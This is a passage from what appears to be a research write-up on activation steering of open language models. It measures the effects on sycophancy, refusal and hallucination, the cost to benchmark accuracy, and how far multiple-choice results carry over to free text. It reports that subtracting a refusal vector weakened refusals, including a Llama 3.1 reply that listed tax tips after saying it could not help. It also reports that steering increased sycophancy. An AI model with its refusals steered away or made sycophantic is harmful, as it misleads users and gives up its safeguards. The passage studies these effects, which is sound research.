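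Raj then tries strengths from −2 to 2 and measures accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A strength meets the budget only if the lower end of the interval for the accuracy change stays within it on all three benchmarks. For example, a 0.5-point drop in MMLU accuracy with an interval from −1.6 to +0.6 fails a budget of 1 point but meets one of 3 points, provided the other two benchmarks pass too. Raj uses the strength that meets the budget and has the largest effect on the behaviour, or leaves the model unsteered if none helps. Each steering direction counts separately, so four models and seven behaviours give 56 cases per budget.

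On new questions, a setting survived if its behavioural effect was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Behavioural effect held | Accuracy stayed within budget | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

Accuracy is the main obstacle at the strictest budget. The percentages have different denominators because they exclude the cases where Raj chose not to steer. Of all 56 cases, 16, 71 and 77 percent survive at budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points, so the 37.5 percent figure understates how restrictive the 1-point budget is. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 points adds little under either way of counting.

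Survival also varied by model. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five steered settings survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest survival rate (8 of 14) and Qwen the highest (12 of 14).

### Whether the learned direction matters

The 56 cases and three budgets yield 109 different steered settings. On new questions, they raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Raj compared each setting with 20 directions from each of three kinds of control:

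- random directions of the same length as the steering vector;
- directions built from the same example pairs, with the two answers swapped in a random selection of pairs;
- random directions adjusted to disturb next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector does.

The average effect of every control was close to zero, but individual controls could still have large effects, because a random direction is as likely to push towards the intended answer as away from it, and these effects cancel in an average. A better measure is how often the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its own 20 controls. It did so in 96.3 percent of settings against random directions of equal length, 84.4 percent against those with an equal effect on unrelated prompts, and 72.5 percent against controls with swapped pairs. For Llama 3.1, the swapped-pair figure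 was only 53.1 percent.

Controls with swapped pairs are hard to beat partly because a random selection can leave much of the original vector intact, as Luo, Liang and Xuan found with similar controls. The 97.5th percentile is also a rough estimate with only 20 draws. Most of the effects therefore seem to depend on the learned direction. But Raj scored all these controls on two-option questions, so they can't show whether the direction matters in free text.

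### Losses and gains on other tasks

The budgets cover three benchmarks. Raj also tested two tasks outside that set, using the settings chosen for the 3-point budget. On one of them, the school mathematics set GSM8K, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The interval for the change lay entirely below zero in 14 of the 56 cases and included zero in the other 42.

Each of those 42 cases used only 64 problems, too few to show that steering was harmless. If steering made the model lose nine right answers and gain three, accuracy would fall by 9.4 points, but the 95 percent interval would run from about −19.7 to +1.0. A typical loss in this experiment would often fail to reach significance in a single case. But chance alone would produce only one or two clear decreases in 56 cases, so 14 is strong evidence that some of the losses are real.

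Stronger steering tended to cause larger drops in performance on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of 0.57. It also tended to worsen performance on the other task, predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, where steering strength and prediction loss had a correlation of 0.82. Perplexity, which is calculated from this loss and measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63 percent on average.

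The drop on GSM8K may be large because the model has to write out a solution, and a disturbance can cause an error at any of the many steps, whereas on the protected benchmarks the model only chooses among given answers. Mathematics may also be easier to disrupt than the subjects those benchmarks cover. Testing the model on a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K problems would help separate the two explanations.

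The intended effects carried over better when the format stayed the same. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions in which a user states political views and tested them on questions about language-technology research, and vice versa. In 14 of 16 cases the answers moved in the intended direction, nine of them clearly. Where the effect had been clear on the original topic, a median of 46.5 percent of it remained on the new one. The hallucination vectors also worked on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which had not been used to build them. In seven of eight cases the answers clearly moved in the intended direction, by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

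Steering one behaviour can also change another. Across 1,176 combinations of model, layer and behaviour pair, vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to have similar effects, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The angle between two vectors therefore predicts the size of a side effect poorly, so researchers have to measure the side effect itself.

### Free-text results and the disagreement over hallucination

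To test free text, Raj wrote or collected 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and gave them to all four models, again with the settings from the 3-point budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each reply from 0 to 4 with no information about which model or setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
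| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended both when Raj added its vector and when Raj subtracted it. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase refusal. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted its vector.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* also found that adding the vector increased sycophancy and did not increase refusal. The studies may also agree on how adding the vector affects the third behaviour, hallucination, although Raj found no consistent effect and the other study reported a clear increase. Most of that increase came from Llama 2 13B, which Raj didn't test. On Llama 2 7B, the only model both studies tested, the increase was just 0.29 on a 10-point scale and could be chance. Raj's rise of 0.22 on a 4-point scale would be 0.55 on a 10-point scale, which is between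 the other study's results for the two Llama 2 models.

The rise after subtracting the vector is harder to explain, but it may be due to chance. If the change in score, averaged over the four models, varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95 percent interval for 24 prompts would be about ±0.4. The changes of 0.22 and the small fall in refusal would then be well within the range expected by chance, while the 0.94 drop in sycophancy would be outside it.

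Other differences between the studies could matter too. Raj rescaled the vectors and limited their strength based on their effect on accuracy, while the other team used the published vectors at twice their original length. The prompts and scoring also differed, and Raj relied on one judge without checking its scores against human ratings. The hallucination vectors did carry over to TruthfulQA's two-option questions in Raj's tests. This suggests the change of format caused more trouble than the change of questions, but confirming it would require testing the same questions in both formats.

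### What a forced choice leaves out

In free text, a model can give a reply that fits neither option of a two-option question. In an example Raj chose for its strong contrast, Llama 3.1 was asked how to avoid paying taxes. With the refusal vector subtracted, it wrote that it couldn't provide information on that, then listed tips such as maximising deductions. A two-option question would have made it either refuse or comply. It also wouldn't have let the model hedge or change the subject, as models can in free text.

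Suppose that of 100 free-text replies, 6 agree with the user, 14 disagree and 80 avoid taking a side. Steering could change these numbers in different ways:

| | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Agreement among replies that take a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before steering | 6 | 14 | 80 | 30% |
| Steering changes which side the model takes | 12 | 8 | 80 | 60% |
| Steering makes the model take a side more often | 18 | 42 | 40 | 30% |

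If a forced choice reflects the balance between the two sides, it shows a large effect in the second row and none in the third, even though the share of sycophantic replies rises more in the third row, from 6 to 18 percent. Renormalised probabilities have the same problem. An effect like the third row's could explain why sycophancy increased in free text without any gain in the multiple-choice margin, but nobody has tested this.

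A forced choice also ends after one token, so it can't show that a model has lost the ability to stop. In Raj's test, Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts with the refusal vector subtracted, and on 5 of 24 with the hallucination vector added. Raj removed these prompts, along with the model's normal replies to them, from that model's comparison. The scores therefore leave out the most severe damage from steering. The other team cut off every reply after 100 tokens, so its test could not have detected this failure.

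### What free-text scoring adds

Each free-text reply takes much longer to generate and score than a single letter, so researchers use fewer prompts, which makes the results less precise. For sycophancy, Raj had less than a tenth as many free-text prompts as two-option test questions. Running more models on the same prompts doesn't fully make up for this, because an unusual prompt can affect every model's results.

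Rubrics can also be unclear. The 0-to-10 refusal scale in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* defines 0 as substantive compliance and 10 as explicitly withholding help. A reply that declines and then helps anyway, like the one about taxes, could reasonably score almost anything in between. As judges, Claude gave all 11 scores, while Gemini tended to give the ones the rubric defined.

If a judge is always too strict or too lenient, the error cancels when researchers subtract the unsteered score, except near the ends of the scale. Errors that depend on the steering don't cancel. The hallucination rubric gives its highest score to confident fabrication, so a vector that only made the model sound more confident could raise the score without adding any false claims. People who use the same rubric may score such replies the same way, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule this out.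 Researchers could rule it out by counting false claims separately from tone.

To test transfer directly, researchers could apply the same vector at the same strength to the same questions, with and without answer options. They would count the free-text replies that show the behaviour, show its opposite, do neither or fail to finish. They could then compare the first two groups with the forced choices, and use the last two to see how many replies the forced choice had left out.
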